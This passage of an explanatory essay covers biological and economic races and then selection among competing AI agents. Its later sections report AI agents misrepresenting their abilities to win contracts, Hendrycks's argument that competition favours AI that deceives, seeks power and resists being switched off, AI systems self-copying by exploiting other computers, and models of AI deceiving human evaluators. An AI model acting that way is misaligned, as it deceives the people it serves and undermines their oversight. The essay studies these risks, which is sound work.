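An experiment with flour beetles gave an apparently opposite result. In *Sexual selection protects against extinction* (2015), Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues bred *Tribolium castaneum*, a pest of stored grain, under strong or weak competition for mates. In the first part, each generation had either 90 males and 10 females or 10 males and 90 females. In the second, each female lived with either five males or one. The researchers chose these numbers so that populations under strong and weak competition should have lost genetic variety at the same rate. Each treatment had three separate populations, which bred for 54 generations in the first part and 45 in the second.

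The researchers then founded 216 families from these populations, half with a history of strong competition and half with a history of weak competition. They mated brothers with sisters in every generation. Inbreeding exposes recessive mutations, which do little harm unless an animal inherits a copy from both parents.

| Families' history | Average generations survived |
|---|---|
| **90 males, 10 females** | 9.24 |
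| **10 males, 90 females** | 6.46 |
| **Five males per female** | 8.50 |
| **One male per female** | 6.21 |

None of the 108 families with a history of weak competition lasted beyond the tenth generation, while eight of the 108 with a history of strong competition were still producing offspring after 20 generations.

Lumley and colleagues' explanation was that a male with many harmful mutations is likely to be in poor condition and to lose out to competing males, so fewer of his mutations reach the next generation.

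Genetic evidence supports the explanation. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, sequenced the genomes of 84 beetles from the populations in the second part of the experiment, which had bred for 156 generations. On the chromosomes other than the X, beetles from the competitive populations carried fewer mutations likely to damage or disable a protein, but had about the same overall genetic variety. The number of such mutations in a population was a better predictor than the mating treatment of how soon its inbred families had died out. However, that comparison rests on only six populations, and the sequenced beetles lived about a hundred generations after the inbreeding test.

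### Why both results can be true

The beetle experiment measured the genetic benefits of past competition after the competition had stopped. For two generations before the test, Lumley and colleagues gave each beetle a single mate, so that any direct harm from competing males would fade. During the test, each male mated only with his sister and had no rivals. The ostracods competed throughout their existence, so their extinction rates reflect both the genetic benefits and the resources males used up.

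The threats were different too. In a small, inbred population, harmful mutations can be the main danger, and removing them may matter more than saving resources. Pointer and colleagues studied populations with a maximum effective size of 40, which lost genetic variety about as quickly as an ideal population of 40 breeding animals. They warn that the benefit may be limited to small populations. In a large one, relatives seldom mate, so recessive mutations do less damage, but males still divert resources from survival.

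The studies may also cover different levels of competition for mates. Half the beetle populations had little or none, whereas the ostracod study compared species that probably all had some. Moderate competition might remove harmful mutations without harming the population too much, while extreme investment in competing might do more harm than good. A population's chance of survival would then be highest at intermediate levels of competition, much as wheat yield is highest at intermediate levels of competitive success, but neither study tested this directly.

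*Fighting Through the Heat* reports an experiment in which a pheromone treatment suppressed fighting between male mites in some populations. At first, more mites survived in these populations than in the untreated ones, but their survival fell faster over the generations, and by the end they had lost their advantage. Competition killed mites from the start, but its benefit took several generations to appear, presumably because the populations had to become inbred first.

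Other experiments have had mixed results on whether competition for mates helps a population adapt to new conditions. *Sexual selection and environmental change* describes several with fruit flies and mites that found no benefit, and others in which competition helped seed beetles adapt to a new food and flour beetles adapt to a pesticide. It would therefore be wrong to claim as a general rule that races between males protect species, or that they destroy them.

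### The species that are missing

Biologists mostly study races that stopped in time, because populations destroyed by a race are no longer there to observe, as Rankin and colleagues point out. Evidence from living species is therefore subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors without counting the failures.

The ostracod figures show how large the bias could be. Suppose half the species in a group were high-investment species with the highest extinction rate, the other half had the lowest rate, and no new species appeared. After five million years, about 4 percent of the high-investment species would still exist, compared with 74 percent of the others. High-investment species would make up only about one in twenty of the survivors, and a biologist studying those survivors might conclude that intense races are rare or that something usually restrains them.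 A study of companies that delegated work to AI would be biased in a similar way if it left out the ones that had since closed.

This filtering may partly explain the restraint seen in living species. In social amoebae, which cooperate to make spores much as *Myxococcus* does, some mutations that would let a cell cheat also stop it from forming spores, so those cheats cannot spread. Rankin and colleagues suggest that species with such safeguards may be common today because species without them died out. If so, the safeguards did not evolve to prevent extinction, and a new race may have none.

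Fossils and laboratory populations reduce survivorship bias because researchers can count the extinctions. Some bias remains, since a species that died out soon after its race began may have left no fossils.

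## Economic models and company data on competitive delegation to AI

In the formula for tree height, a trunk's only use is to lift a tree above its neighbours, whereas AI may do useful work for a firm whether or not any rival has it. Including this benefit changes how much harm a race can do to the competitors.

### A height formula for firms

This is again only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real industry. Let h be the level of delegation at one firm and H the level at its rivals. Each unit of delegation brings a productive benefit b, which the firm keeps whatever its rivals do. The firm then nets

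1 + bh + s(h − H) − ch²/2

As before, s is the value of being one unit ahead, and the last term is the absolute cost. For a firm, this cost might include fees for AI systems, uncaught mistakes and lost staff expertise. It grows with the square of h because a firm would delegate the most suitable tasks first.

One more unit of delegation adds b + s and subtracts ch, so each firm stops at (b + s)/c. If the firms could choose one level for everybody, nobody would be ahead, s would drop out, and the best level would be b/c. At the level they actually reach, each firm nets

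1 + (b² − s²)/(2c)

At the best common level, each would net 1 + b²/(2c). With s at 0.1 and c at 0.01, the results are:

| Productive benefit b | Level firms reach | Best common level | Return they get | Best common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **0.05** | 15 | 5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| **0.2** | 30 | 20 | 2.5 | 3 |

Firms delegate too much whenever s is positive, but they end up worse off than with no delegation only if s exceeds b. The loss from the race, s²/(2c), does not depend on b, so it is 0.5 in every row. A more useful technology leaves this loss unchanged but makes it easier to overlook, since firms that net 2.5 have little reason to suspect that they could have netted 3.

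Halving c, which makes delegation cheaper, doubles both the benefit and the waste. The return falls from 0.625 to 0.25 when b is 0.05, but rises from 2.5 to 4 when b is 0.2. So cheaper AI could make firms better off if b is larger than s, or worse off if s is larger.

The two are hard to tell apart. Suppose b is 0.05 and one firm delegates up to level 10 while its rivals delegate nothing. That firm nets 2 and each rival nets 1. If they all delegate up to level 10, each nets 1, the same as before AI. A study that compares firms using AI with firms that don't would measure b and s together, so it could find a large gain even if the industry as a whole gains nothing.

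### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study a different kind of loss in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers with AI reduces sales at every firm those workers used to buy from.

In their model, an industry consists of identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its jobs to automate, using AI that does the same work as a person for less money. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so each further job is harder to automate. Workers spend a fixed fraction of their income on the industry's products, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on them. Laid-off workers recover part of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. All the firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so they split customers' spending equally. Everyone can foresee the consequences.

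One set of illustrative values from the paper shows how the trap works. Suppose a worker's wage is 100 and AI can do the same job for 30, saving the firm 70. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their wages and spend half their income in the industry, so each lost job reduces the industry's sales by 35. If there are seven firms, the one that cut the job loses 5 of this and its rivals lose 30. Automating each job also has an integration cost, which rises by 1 for every percentage point of jobs the firm has already automated. A firm deciding alone continues until that cost reaches 65, the 70 it saves minus the 5 it loses in sales, and so automates 65 percent of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35 percent.

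The same formulas give these results for different numbers of firms. Without automation, the gain in profit would be zero and workers' income would be 100.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| **Two** | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| **Seven** | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| **Very many** | 70% | 0 | 51 |

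More competition makes owners and workers worse off, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys. A monopolist bears the whole loss and so stops at the most profitable level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that because owners lose too, even someone who cared only about profits would want less automation. But workers lose far more in this example. When seven firms compete instead of deciding jointly, owners lose 4.5 per job and workers lose 21. The owners are still slightly better off than if no firm had automated, and would be worse off only if AI saved less than 65 per job.

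### Cheaper AI and more productive AI

If the cost of AI falls from 30 to 20, the seven firms automate 75 percent of jobs, whereas they would automate 45 percent if they decided together. The gap stays at 30 percentage points. As AI becomes even cheaper and easier to integrate, both figures reach 100 percent and the gap closes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating this as a cure, because by then automating every job is the most profitable choice even for firms that decide together.

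When AI produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending, which gives every firm another reason to automate. Once they have all done so, their shares are equal again, and the extra output has only lowered the price. The authors call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. It widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximise their joint profit, because firms automate more while the profit-maximising level stays the same.

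But the lower price is good for customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, leaves out the extra goods people can buy. They do not claim that more productive AI makes society poorer overall.

### Why they reject every remedy but a tax

A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, would raise sales. But the payment does not depend on how many jobs a firm cuts, so firms would have the same reasons to cut them. A basic income could also make matters worse by attracting more firms into the industry. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the state takes a fifth of all profit, the most profitable level of automation stays the same.

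Retraining helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If they recovered all their lost income, the gap would close, and if they earned more than before, firms would automate too little. But studies of past layoffs have found large, lasting losses of earnings. Giving workers a share of profits also narrows the gap, but cannot close it while workers spend part of that money elsewhere. No firm would offer such shares on its own, because it would pay for all of them and receive only a fraction of the extra sales.

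Firms might instead agree to automate less. If four of the seven did so, they would take into account 20 of the 35 in lost sales and automate 50 percent of their jobs. The other three would stay at 65 percent and benefit from the four firms' restraint. Only an agreement among all seven would bring automation down to 35 percent, and each member would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate, which rules out a binding contract.

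The remaining option is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rivals. In the example, the tax is 30, which raises the cost of AI from 30 to 60 and reduces the share of jobs the firms automate to 35 percent. The revenue could pay for retraining, which could allow the tax to fall over time. A government would have to find out how much each firm had automated, and a tax in one country might push the work abroad.

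The case against the other remedies therefore depends on the model's assumptions, most importantly that the lost spending disappears. The June 2026 version of the paper discusses a serious objection. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so automation increases saving. In an economy without frictions, interest rates would then fall until someone else borrowed and spent the money. Total demand would recover, and there would be no case for the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this argument but reply that it fails when interest rates are already near zero, or when laid-off workers cannot borrow. Their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so it cannot settle the question.

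They also change their recommendation for a future in which AI does nearly all work. The tax on automation would then have nothing left to correct. The remaining problem would be that people had lost their wages and had nothing to replace them, and a basic income funded by a tax on profits would be the better remedy.

### More like a pasture than a canopy

The trap and the height formula have the same algebra. Let b be the saving from automating a job minus all the sales lost as a result, which is 35 in the example, and let s be the part of those lost sales that falls on rivals, which is 30. With c at 100, the formula for firms gives the same results of 65 percent, 35 percent and a gain of 1.6. Figures for an industry's automation and profits could therefore fit either kind of race.

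A tree that grows taller takes light from its neighbours, but in the basic version of the trap, a firm that automates alone takes no customers from its rivals, because all the firms still have equal sales. It keeps its saving while everyone shares the damage to the market, as on Hardin's pasture. A firm that refuses to automate gives up the saving but keeps its customers, so it loses much less than it would if, as is claimed, a cautious firm lost its market. A firm's rank among its rivals matters only when AI also raises output.

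Firms in the basic model over-automate, but they are not in a delegation race, because no firm automates in response to its rivals. Each firm's best choice is to automate 65 percent, whether its rivals automate everything or nothing.

### When other firms' choices matter

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) also assumes that wages support sales, but in its model a firm's best choice depends on what other firms do. Every firm in the model already uses AI. A law practice or design studio, for example, can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or let AI take over much of the team's work. The team provides a better service and earns more on each sale, but the firm must pay the team's salaries even when business is slow. Automation reduces this fixed payroll, and the firm pays for AI by use.

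Suppose a team earns its firm an extra 20 cents on each dollar of sales, and automation would save $100,000 a year in salaries. The team is worth keeping if sales exceed $500,000. If every firm in the region keeps its team, the staff's spending might hold sales at $600,000 per firm. If every firm automates, sales might drop to $400,000. Like an ESS, each outcome is stable against a change by a single firm, because no firm gains by automating alone in the first case or by rehiring alone in the second. All the firms earn more when they all keep their teams.

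From the same starting number of teams, firms can either rebuild or automate, depending on whether they expect the market to grow or shrink. The remedy can therefore be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms with teams until the teams are back. The payments would then stop, because no firm would gain by automating alone. When the link between wages and sales is too weak to affect a firm's choice, their model gives the same kind of result as the AI Layoff Trap, in which restraint needs permanent support.

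But the firms in this model automate because others do, without competing with them for clients. Each is the main supplier of its own service, and a law practice loses business when a design studio lays people off, because those people no longer hire lawyers. The result also depends on specialists adding enough value to earn the higher margin. If AI alone could match them, the advantage of keeping a team would shrink or vanish.

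### Models in which rank matters more

*The Tragedy of Productivity* models working hours in a market where customers spend a fixed total amount. When productivity rises, a firm can produce more or give its staff shorter hours. A firm that produces more can gain revenue only by taking it from other firms. The paper derives the exact condition, in terms of each firm's hours and market share, under which all firms expand even though firms and workers would both be better off if none did. A computer has checked the proofs, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But fixed total spending is a strong assumption, because it excludes new spending on products that AI has made better or cheaper.

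Fixed revenue is more plausible in financial trading, where one investor's gain from a wrong price is largely another's loss. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, institutions use AI to find patterns that predict prices. When an institution trades on a pattern, the price moves and leaves less for the next one. AI systems trained on the same data tend to find the same patterns, so each pattern disappears faster as more institutions use AI. The time it takes to lose half its value is

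0.693 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and δ is the rate at which AI users wear it away. The model sets θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70 percent of institutions using AI, it falls to 18 months. This implies that AI users wear patterns away at more than twice the natural rate.

This model is closer to the canopy than the AI Layoff Trap is, since the value of a pattern depends on how many others are trading on it. But AI also becomes less useful for trading as more rivals adopt it, which should discourage further adoption, and this has no equivalent among trees. In the model, managers' fear for their reputations if they depart from what most of the industry does pushes the other way. The proof that institutions end up spending heavily for no net gain requires this fear to be strong enough, in addition to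 competition for profits.

The trading is also partly useful, because AI makes prices more accurate up to a point. But the model predicts that institutions will use AI beyond that point and make crashes worse.

The paper's supporting evidence is weak. In simulated data that the researchers tuned to resemble real filings, the portfolios of institutions using AI became 58 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024, compared with 19 percent for other institutions. The researchers acknowledge that such simulations cannot show that AI caused the change. The paper's figures for AI adoption also conflict. It assumes adoption of about 70 percent when explaining the stock market's "Flash Crash" of May 2010, but its history of AI in investing gives adoption as below 20 percent until about 2012.

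### What firms say about their rivals

In a June 2026 blog post on survey findings, the ECB, the euro area's central bank, called peer pressure a key driver of intensive AI use. Firms that see their peers investing in AI fear a competitive disadvantage and feel they need to use it more intensively themselves. Among other reasons, firms at an early stage of AI use often mention lower costs and greater efficiency, while intensive users more often mention growth, research and new products.

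This is the best evidence that rivalry affects delegation, but it does not show how much. The survey asked firms about their own use of AI and how widely they thought their competitors had invested in it, according to an article in the bank's *Economic Bulletin*, ECB (2026). A firm that uses AI heavily may simply pay more attention to its competitors' use of it. Firms in the same market may also adopt AI at the same time because a new product suits them all.

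Intensive use was also rare. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed two 2025 rounds of the survey, covering about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. Around 70 percent used AI to some extent, but only 7 percent described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

Commercial surveys report stronger pressure. In the poll described in Entnerd's *Bloomberg Survey*, nearly half of more than 300 senior decision-makers at European financial firms thought their firms risked losing market share if they fell behind in AI. Tech.co's *Study* asked managers where the pressure to adopt AI was coming from, and reports that 58 percent of businesses using AI started because of pressure from competitors. The question presupposes that there was some pressure, and the answers don't show how many businesses would have adopted AI anyway.

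Even if firms really do adopt AI for fear of losing customers, this is not necessarily wasteful. They might lose customers because their rivals had become more efficient, as in Frank's example of the hawks. To tell whether adoption is wasteful, researchers need to know what firms gain from AI as well as why they adopt it.

### Whether the gains last

Altiorem's *Firm data on AI* describes parallel surveys of senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to TBPN Digest (2026), 80 percent of the about 6,000 respondents reported that AI had no effect on productivity, and on average they expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

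The answers could mean that b is small and that firms are buying AI mainly to keep up with one another, but other explanations fit equally well. Many of these firms may have hardly used AI, and those that did may still have been learning how. The surveys also ended in January 2026, so they don't cover any gains from AI systems released since then.

Finance offers better evidence on whether gains fade. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that hedge funds using ChatGPT earned higher abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what standard models of risk predict. This compares users with non-users, so it measures b and s together. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested a trading strategy based on a language model's reading of company news. In the October 2025 version of their study, they report that the strategy's returns declined as more people adopted language models.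 A positional advantage should fade in this way, although other market changes over the same period could have contributed to the decline.

ChatGPT outages allow another kind of test because they take the tool away from all its users at once, much as Suttie removed the antlers of every stag in an enclosure. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume dropped markedly during outages, especially in the shares of companies with recent news, and that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. So even in trading, where rank matters most, AI seems to have some value beyond giving traders an advantage over each other.

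None of these studies separates b from s, which would require measuring what a firm's rivals lose when it adopts AI as well as what the firm gains. They also don't show whether gains fade outside finance, or whether firms that hold back lose customers as a result.

How much firms lose in absolute terms by delegating to AI is just as uncertain. The surveys do not measure the expertise or oversight that firms give up, and they mostly count the use of AI rather than delegation. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to tidy their emails and a bank that lets AI approve loans could both be counted as users.

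The AI Layoff Trap makes a testable prediction that mass layoffs can lower profits by reducing customers' spending. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so a fall in profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain any other way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to show this effect, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where regulatory reports make both AI use and revenue unusually easy to see.

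## Experiments with competing AI agents and the dispute over selection

In the economic models, managers decide how much to delegate, whereas trees compete for height because of natural selection. If selection works on firms in a similar way, an industry could end up delegating heavily to AI without any manager intending it, because the firms that delegated less had shrunk or closed.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for selection in 1970. Members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some types must leave more offspring than others. None of these requires genes, so selection could act on firms' practices, which differ, persist from year to year, and spread when successful firms grow or others copy them. It could also act on AI systems, since developers build new versions from old ones, and users run many copies of some versions and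 none of others.

The experiments so far have mostly concerned selection among AI systems, which would change what kind of AI does the work. Selection among firms would change how much work goes to AI. Either kind of selection could happen without the other.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market that meets all three requirements. In each run, 20 AI agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. A typical problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

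Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In another, errors were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The same language model altered the prompts, with instructions only to vary them. No agent had access to the payment rules, feedback or any memory of earlier rounds.

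A third, neutral version had no payments. The researchers ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors fined** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Tokens charged** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent had to answer 80 percent of problems correctly to break even. An agent that got 37 percent right lost about 215 units a round. By the last rounds, surviving prompts included "Work through each problem step by step". In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and surviving prompts included "Silence is mandatory". The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection would probably have kept changing the prompts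 if the rounds had continued.

### Why accuracy collapsed

Altering prompts could change the agents even without selection, for example if the language model tended to make every prompt more detailed. The neutral version tested for this by replacing two randomly chosen agents in each round with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but success no longer affected which agents reproduced.

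Accuracy in the neutral version rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or altering the prompts may itself have made the agents more careful. Selection therefore probably accounts for only part of the rise to 94 percent in the market with fines. The fall to 10 percent is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy rose in the neutral version. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

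Accuracy fell in the token market, though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits. They depend on the same mechanism, so they change together. A language model is more likely to solve a hard arithmetic problem if it writes out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing also produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral version, so selection did not create it. Egg companies may have bred aggressive hens in a similar way when they selected for laying.

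This was selection without a positional race. An agent's earnings depended only on its own answers, so s would be zero in the formula for firms. Rivals mattered only when a bankrupt agent was replaced, because only the five most profitable survivors could be copied. The most profitable way to answer was the same whatever the other agents did, so agents had no reason to escalate. In a real market, the people relying on wrong answers would bear the loss, which is an externality.

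The experiment suggests how the quality of a firm's work could fall without any manager choosing that. If the firm keeps its cheapest AI agents and copies their settings, it may also be selecting for careless work. Pilgrim and colleagues think this is less likely where people check the answers, but people sometimes can't or don't check. Their experiment used one model and one kind of task, and it never penalized errors and token use together, although many buyers care about both quality and price.

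Pilgrim and colleagues cite another experiment, by Ying and colleagues, that is closer to positional competition. Agents bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. They began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Because these agents changed by revising themselves, the experiment shows adaptation to competition but not selection.

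### People and language models in a development race

If firms are in a race, the AI systems they delegate to might escalate it or show restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a game about two companies developing AI. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had designed the game for an earlier experiment with people.

In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more in the round itself, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which it has a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead wins a prize of 100, or the players split it if they are tied.

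A winner may then lose everything, including its earnings from the rounds. The chance of this is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. A loser always keeps its earnings from the rounds.

This is positional competition because the prize depends on rank. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose safe development can each expect about 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 61 points at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Compared with safe play, they therefore lose more than half their expected points at the middle and highest risks, but none at the lowest.

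An evolutionary model of the game nevertheless predicts 98 percent unsafe play at the middle risk level because, as in Dawkins's forest, a player who holds back loses the prize. At the highest risk level, it predicts only 2 percent.

Pham and colleagues compared how often people and seven language models chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
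|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73–83% |

People varied much more than any single model did. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People played all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If many firms delegated to the same model, their behaviour might become more alike, which could be good or bad.

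People and Claude Sonnet 5 chose their next move mainly in response to what the rival had just done, as the definition of a delegation race requires. Claude Opus 5 instead responded to the level of risk, choosing unsafe development almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices at the lowest risk would count as a lack of restraint in the table, but they did not harm either player.

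### Whether cautious play would last

The models played against copies of themselves, like the pure stands in the crop experiments. A cautious model has little to lose from restraint when its rival is equally cautious. Testing whether that restraint would last against a less cautious model requires having different models play each other.

The game's arithmetic suggests it might not. Suppose one player always chooses safe development in a nine-round race. Its rival can win by choosing unsafe development once, and even at the highest risk this gives the rival only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. The rival can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

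A firm could also remove a model's caution by changing its instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented executives with different attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, were almost unrelated to how they played. The models' restraint therefore depended heavily on what whoever wrote the instructions wanted, and competition could affect that person too.

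Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not include this one and may have understood the game better. But the result shows that a model can make a plausible series of moves without following a strategy.

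### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects firms to delegate more decisions as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable, and to drop their checks after long periods without an obvious mistake. He argues, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that firms that resist lose business. He connects this selection among firms with selection among AI systems, because firms adopt the most effective AI they can find and so determine which kinds spread.

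Hendrycks compares an AI agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It should tend to achieve more, and firms will copy it. Hendrycks expects this process to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls such agents selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. This process could be much faster than biological evolution because software can pass through many generations quickly.

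On this account, safe AI from a few careful developers would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous AI would spread, like the taller trees in Dawkins's forest. But being willing to break the law helps an agent only if doing so brings a net benefit. If courts, customers or regulators catch enough lawbreaking and punish it heavily enough, the less scrupulous agent could do worse. Hendrycks presents the scenario as a hypothetical illustration, so it is not evidence of how often that would happen.

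### AI as a domesticated species

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's requirements, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. Dog breeding meets the same requirements, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But the outcome depends on what breeders select for, and they have produced many gentle, obedient dogs because they often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding.

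Boudry and Friederich ask who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. They consider AI domesticated, at least so far, because people decide which models to build, keep and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers can also redesign a system completely or borrow features from an unrelated one, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes that parents pass to offspring.

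They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources. They also stress that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

Pilgrim and colleagues' token market is a less dramatic example of the last point. The experimenters controlled all reproduction, so the agents were domesticated in this sense, yet most ended up giving useless answers. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a particular result, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed simply by favouring certain animals. Firms that keep whichever AI agents cost least would be closer to the second, because they would control reproduction but not the result.

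Their reply mostly does not address the delegation race. A cautious firm could lose customers to a rival even if the rival's AI is perfectly obedient. Obedient AI might speed up delegation, because managers would have less reason to keep decisions for themselves.

### The 2026 exchange over who controls reproduction

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in a 2026 paper that AI may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and his co-authors think AI is nearer to escaping human control.

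One disagreement concerns AI models that anyone can download and change. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who argue that selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. A developer may select for docility, but an online platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack computers.

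Boudry replies that selection by many independent people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the traditional crops and breeds without any central plan. He argues that because people want different things, one type of selfish AI is less likely to take over. That is reasonable when buyers' aims differ, but competition can give them the same aim. If every firm in an industry has to cut costs, a thousand independent buyers could push AI in the same direction.

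Another disagreement is over whether people can judge what they are selecting. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that people can test complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But the comparison offers limited reassurance, because a breeder's mistake with one dog does much less damage than a rare failure in an AI system that thousands of firms use.

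Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that deceptive AI could gain influence over people and eventually the ability to reproduce by itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that this behaviour did not come from evolution. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because their reproduction does not depend on whether a deception succeeds. A moth with misleading wing patterns, by contrast, survives to leave more offspring.

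Boudry nevertheless supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He doubts that escaped agents would destroy humanity, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but this evidence suffers from survivorship bias.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a practical test of the distinction. An assessor would check whether a system can create new copies, pass on changes such as rewritten prompts, vary itself, and act on the outside world, and whether it faces selection. This would be more informative than asking whether AI in general is domesticated, because one firm could run some systems that pass on their changes and others that don't.

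### When selection relies on imperfect tests

Boudry's argument about deception assumes that successful deception does not affect reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses what happens when it does. In this model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. People therefore control reproduction but not the variation they select from. If a system can gain computing power by deceiving the human judges as well as through real ability, selection favours both deception and ability.

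Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined task, judged by objective criteria instead of by people. Agents would then gain nothing by flattering a judge. But the number of tokens in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was also an objective measure, and selecting on it destroyed accuracy. A measure has to be hard to manipulate and cover everything that matters to the user.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how the quality of a test affects the result of selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value, which may be harmful. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. When scores were unrelated to true value, harmful beliefs with good scores rose from an expected starting share of about a quarter of all beliefs to 35 percent. When scores matched true value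 perfectly, such beliefs disappeared. Selecting more strongly on the same test hardly changed the final share. In a more complex version, deception fell significantly only when the tests changed over time and the evaluators also became better at recognising true value.

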